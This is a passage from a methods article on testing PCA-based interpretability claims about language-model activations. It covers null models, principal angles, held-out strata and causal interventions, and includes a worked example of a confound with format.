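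General guidance has been published since late 2025, but there is no common standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state what they are explaining, report uncertainty and test findings against null models. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists criteria for judging interpretability studies, including whether effects are clearly larger than the baseline or its variability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that an auditor should be able to recompute every statistic, and that an explanation should be rejected if it still holds when labels or weights are randomised. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey by statisticians, still finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

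The protocol below applies this guidance to PCA plots and adds steps that follow from the dependence of PCA on the mix of inputs.

| Step | Error it catches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the inputs, the settings and the number of plots | Results nobody can repeat; one lucky plot chosen from many | Reporting settings is established; counting plots is a recommendation |
| 2. Refit on other weights, strata and samples | Axes that depend on the mix or the sample | Bootstrapping is established; reweighting and leaving out strata are recommendations |
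| 3. Compare with a suitable null model | Structure that the method produces by itself | Shuffled labels are established; nulls matched to the claim are a recommendation with precedents in neuroscience |
| 4. Test on held-out inputs and strata, against metadata | Overfitting and shortcuts | Held-out inputs are established; the other two are recommendations with some precedents |
| 5. Intervene on the model | Directions that the model doesn't use | Established for causal claims |

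### Report what went into the plot

A reader needs to know the model, layer and token position, the number of inputs in each stratum, and any inputs or tokens the researcher removed. The caption should also give the mean the researcher subtracted, the number of activations behind each point, and the explained variance of each plotted component. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* gives most of this for its averaged activations. It states the averaging rule, the 64 rows behind each fit, and the reason for choosing layer 1, which was its high probe score.

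Explained variance should accompany every panel, because it can change greatly between layers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits a separate PCA at each layer and labels the plots as descriptive. The first two components explain 59.5% of the variance at layer 0, 94.3% at layer 12 and 52.4% at layer 33.

Panels fitted separately are hard to compare because their axes can differ. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) therefore fits one PCA to the points from both layers it compares, so that movement between the panels can't come from a change of axes. However, the two layers then become two strata, and as the derivation for two groups shows, PC1 will mostly show which layer a point came from if their means lie far apart. Subtracting each layer's mean before the shared fit avoids this,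 but it also hides any movement of the whole cloud.

The number of plots examined matters because researchers usually publish only a few of them. Plotting all ten pairs of the first five components at each layer of a 32-layer model and each of four token positions gives 1,280 plots. If random data produced a pattern as good as the published one in one plot out of 200, about six of the 1,280 would show such a pattern by chance.

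*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper deliberately omits the same correction when analyzing a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. It records activations for 300 film-review sentences and correlates every principal component at every layer with whether the review is positive. Several of the correlations are nominally significant.

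The usual correction, dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, is too strict here because neighbouring layers give similar plots. A better method is to score the pattern, for example by the accuracy of a threshold on PC1, and then shuffle the labels many times. For each shuffle, the researcher repeats the entire search over layers, positions and components and keeps the best score. The published plot's score should be higher than most of these best scores. This method works only if the researcher remembers every plot they looked at and can score the pattern they saw.

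### Refit the projection and compare the planes

Refitting the projection in three ways tests for different sources of instability. Giving every stratum equal weight shows whether the axes depend on each stratum's share of the dataset. Leaving out each stratum in turn shows whether an axis exists only because of one stratum. Researchers should do this for each value of each property, for example by dropping one whole topic and then one whole format. Refitting on bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement and contain as many inputs as the dataset, shows how much the axes depend on which inputs the researcher collected.

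Comparing the refitted PC1 with the old one is a poor measure of change, because two components with similar variance can swap order, which changes only the plot's orientation. Principal angles instead measure the difference between whole planes. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) defines the first principal angle as the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

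Let the columns of A and B be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. Then

cos θ_i = σ_i(AᵀB),

where σ_i is the i-th largest singular value. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives the proof. Any unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form Aa and Bb, with a and b of length 1, so their dot product is aᵀ(AᵀB)b. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of AᵀB, and the same argument applies to the remaining directions.

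Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, summarise the angles between two k-dimensional subspaces in one number:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θ_i.

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If PC1 and PC2 swap, both angles are 0° and the overlap stays at 1. If PC2 and PC3 swap, the angles are 0° and 90° and the overlap falls to 0.5.

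Researchers often compare the overlap between two subspaces with the overlap between random ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces for this, and Sharma and colleagues found that their two-dimensional subspaces were far more stable under bootstrapping than random ones. This baseline is easy to beat because two random planes in d dimensions have an expected overlap of only 2/d, which is about 0.0005 for 4,096 dimensions.

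Activations don't fill the space evenly. For two unrelated vectors drawn from the activations' own distribution, the expected squared cosine is about 1/p_eff, where p_eff is the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 34, two planes, each spanned by a pair of such vectors, overlap by about 0.06, over 100 times the usual random-plane baseline. A fair comparison should draw the random planes using the activations' covariance. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds another reference point, the overlap between subspaces from independently trained models.

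Principal angles compare only the directions that two planes contain, not how much variance lies along each direction or how the points are arranged. Stability is also not evidence that a pattern is meaningful. Bookstein's triangle, for instance, remained when any one specimen was removed, even though the three groups came from one distribution.

### Choose a null model that fits the claim

A null model should keep everything that could produce the pattern for uninteresting reasons and remove only the structure the researcher claims to have found, so different claims need different null models.

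| Claim | Null model | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements separate | Labels shuffled within each stratum | The activations and each stratum's share of true statements |
| The dimensions vary together | Each column permuted separately | Each dimension's own distribution |
| The points form clusters or a ring | Simulated normal data with the same covariance | The components and their explained variance |
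| A path turns at a meaningful layer or time | Simulated paths with the same smoothness | The dependence of each position on earlier ones |
| Group averages differ | Inputs assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, then averaged | The group sizes and the averaging |
| The model learned the structure | The same architecture with random weights | The inputs and the architecture |

To get a p-value, the researcher runs the same analysis on N null datasets and counts how many (k) score at least as well as the real data. The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so the smallest possible value is just under 0.05 with 20 null datasets and about 0.002 with 500.

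Shuffled labels are the most common null in interpretability, and researchers sometimes conclude too much from them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that probes for short-term against long-term choices score about 80–99% with real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. It concludes that the signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept". But a probe that detected only vocabulary would also pass this test, and the paper attributes the clear PCA clusters in one of its datasets to vocabulary. Probing a copy of the model with random weights would better test whether training produced the signal.

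Permuting columns fails as a control for anything ordered in time or by layer, because it destroys the autocorrelation (the resemblance between neighbouring points) that makes a random walk appear as an arc in the projection. Attention researchers met the same problem when they looked for rhythms in behaviour. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* points out that shuffling data in time tests for any temporal structure, which a random walk has even without a rhythm.

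Neuroscientists use several null models that preserve smoothness. Phase randomisation breaks each time series into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. As *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* explains, this preserves autocorrelation, and using the same random shifts for every series also preserves the covariance between them. A method by Elsayed and Cunningham, which *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies to brain recordings, simulates data with the same means and correlations as the real data across time, neurons and conditions.

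For a path through a model's layers, a simple null keeps the length of each layer's update but gives it a random direction. Phase randomisation is poorly suited to such a path because it treats the last point as a neighbour of the first. For claims that activations track a label over time, *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* offers another null. It shifts each recording along the time axis by a random amount, the same for all neurons, which leaves the smoothness almost intact but breaks the match with the label.

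PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so data simulated from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real data will have nearly the same components and explained variance. Comparing the two can't test whether PC1 is large, but it can test whether clusters, gaps or rings on the plot go beyond what the covariance alone would produce.

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) applied this null to 300-dimensional word embeddings. A standard estimator of how many dimensions the data locally occupy gave 26 to 27 for the real embeddings and 61 to 71 for the simulated ones, so the low figure reflects real structure. But a measure of tree-like shape was within two standard deviations of its null.

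Quigley then retrained embeddings on text with the words shuffled, to test whether the structure came from which words occur together. At most 13% of the drop in local dimension remained. But with one training method, the shuffled text still produced 91% of another apparent effect, an unusually large overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words. Beating the covariance null was therefore not enough to attribute that second effect to the text.

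Some nulls can't test a PCA plot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as one option, but rotating every activation in the same way preserves all distances, so the plot stays the same, except that it may be mirrored.

A result that beats a suitable null still needs further checks. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test that links sparse-autoencoder features to concepts rejected all 16 fake features. But deleting features that had passed the test produced the predicted effect on the model for only 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

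### Test on inputs the projection has not seen

A researcher who finds a pattern and tests it on the same inputs will nearly always confirm it. Dividing the inputs into three parts before plotting anything avoids this. The first part is used to fit the components, the second to choose the layer and form the interpretation, and the third to test that interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its data 60/20/20 in this way. The test inputs must go through the projection already fitted, with the mean of the first part subtracted, because refitting PCA on them would produce new axes.

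Random splits contain the same strata, so they can't show whether the pattern extends to a new topic or format. Holding out whole strata can test this, and the bracket experiments by Friedman and colleagues show how much results may differ between the two kinds of split. Each test should also include a classifier that sees only metadata, such as topic, format and length, because such a classifier achieved most of a probe's apparent performance in the study of conflicting instructions. *Falsehood and Impossibility* plots its probe accuracy next to a baseline that uses only the number of tokens.

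A metadata baseline covers only the properties the researcher thought to record. A held-out stratum does not help if it has the same confound as the rest of the data.

### Intervene

To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and measure the output, on inputs that played no part in finding the direction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between represented and used information one of their principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They also caution that a small effect from deleting a component doesn't prove that the model didn't use it, because later parts of the model can partly compensate.

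Positive results can also mislead, because an intervention may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues check for this by splitting a direction into a part that later weights can read and a part that has no effect on their output, then repeating the intervention with the readable part alone. In GPT-2 Small, one direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8% of predictions, and its readable part still flipped 63.1%. A direction inside an MLP flipped 4.2%, and its readable part flipped 0.2%.

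Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. An effect that depends mostly on the unreadable part is therefore best treated as a warning sign, and the researcher needs other evidence that the model uses the direction.

### A worked run

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, 900 about geography and 100 about history. In each topic, half are plain sentences and half are quiz questions with an answer. In both topics, 90% of the plain sentences are true, but only 10% of the quiz answers are.

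The activations have 100 dimensions. Format shifts them by ±3 along one direction, topic by ±2 along a second, and truth by ±1 along a third, and these three directions are perpendicular. Sentence length adds normally distributed variation with variance 3 along a fourth direction, and every dimension has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of the four directions has a nonzero component in all 100 dimensions.

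PC1 explains 25% of the variance and PC2 explains 8%. When the researcher colours the points by truth, 90% of the statements are on the expected side of PC1, which looks like a truth direction. It actually lies about 15° from the format direction. The checks give these results:

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | Principal angles of about 3° and 6° | The plane is stable under resampling |
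| Equal weights for the four strata | PC1 stays, PC2 changes from length to topic; angles of 0° and 90° | PC2 depends on the mix |
| Leave out history | Almost no change | PC1 doesn't depend on having two topics |
| Leave out quiz answers | PC1 becomes length; true and false overlap | The separation needs both formats |
| Permuted columns | PC1 explains 1.7% instead of 25% | The dimensions vary together |
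| Labels shuffled over all statements | 50% on the expected side | PC1 is related to the label |
| Labels shuffled within each format | 90% every time | Format explains the whole relationship |
| Format as the only predictor | 90% | PC1 adds nothing to the metadata |
| Fit on geography, test on history | 90% | History has the same confound |
| New statements, half of each format true | 50% | PC1 is not a truth direction |

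PC1 passes the bootstrap, the column permutation, the ordinary label shuffle and the held-out topic test. A paper that reported only those four checks would seem thorough but still be wrong. The checks that expose the error all involve format, so researchers can run them only if they recorded format as a stratum.

The activations contain a truth direction. Averaging the difference between the activations for true and false statements within each format gives a direction that classifies about 96% of the new statements correctly. Truth accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the original data, so it doesn't appear on the plot.

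For the intervention, suppose each unit along the truth direction raises the log odds that the model answers "true" by 0.8, and format has no effect. Adding two units of the estimated truth direction raises the log odds by about 1.5. Adding two units of PC1 raises them by about 0.4, while random vectors raise or lower them by around 0.16. PC1 has some effect because it contains a little of the truth direction. An intervention on PC1 alone could therefore seem to confirm the wrong interpretation. Comparing its effect with that of the estimated truth direction prevents this.

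### Do exploratory plots need all this?

Many researchers make plots to get ideas, and requiring ten checks would slow them down for little benefit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which argues for stricter testing, explicitly exempts work that generates hypotheses. Some papers also don't use their plots as evidence. *Representations in Motion* (2026), for example, states that its PCA plots are only for visualisation and computes every measure in the full activation space.

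The objection holds for unpublished plots and for published plots from which the text draws no conclusions. It doesn't hold when a paper uses a plot as evidence that a model represents something, because that claim needs support whatever the plot was first made for. Readers can make the same inference from a plot labeled "exploratory", so even an illustrative plot should come with the details in step 1, including how many other plots the researcher looked at.

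The remaining steps also take fairly little work. Reweighting, leaving out strata, bootstrapping and shuffling labels all reuse saved activations. A random-weight copy needs one more pass over the inputs and no training. Testing new inputs that cross the label with its likely confounds takes more work, but it finally settled the question in the worked run. A researcher who has time for only one check beyond the basics should usually choose this test.
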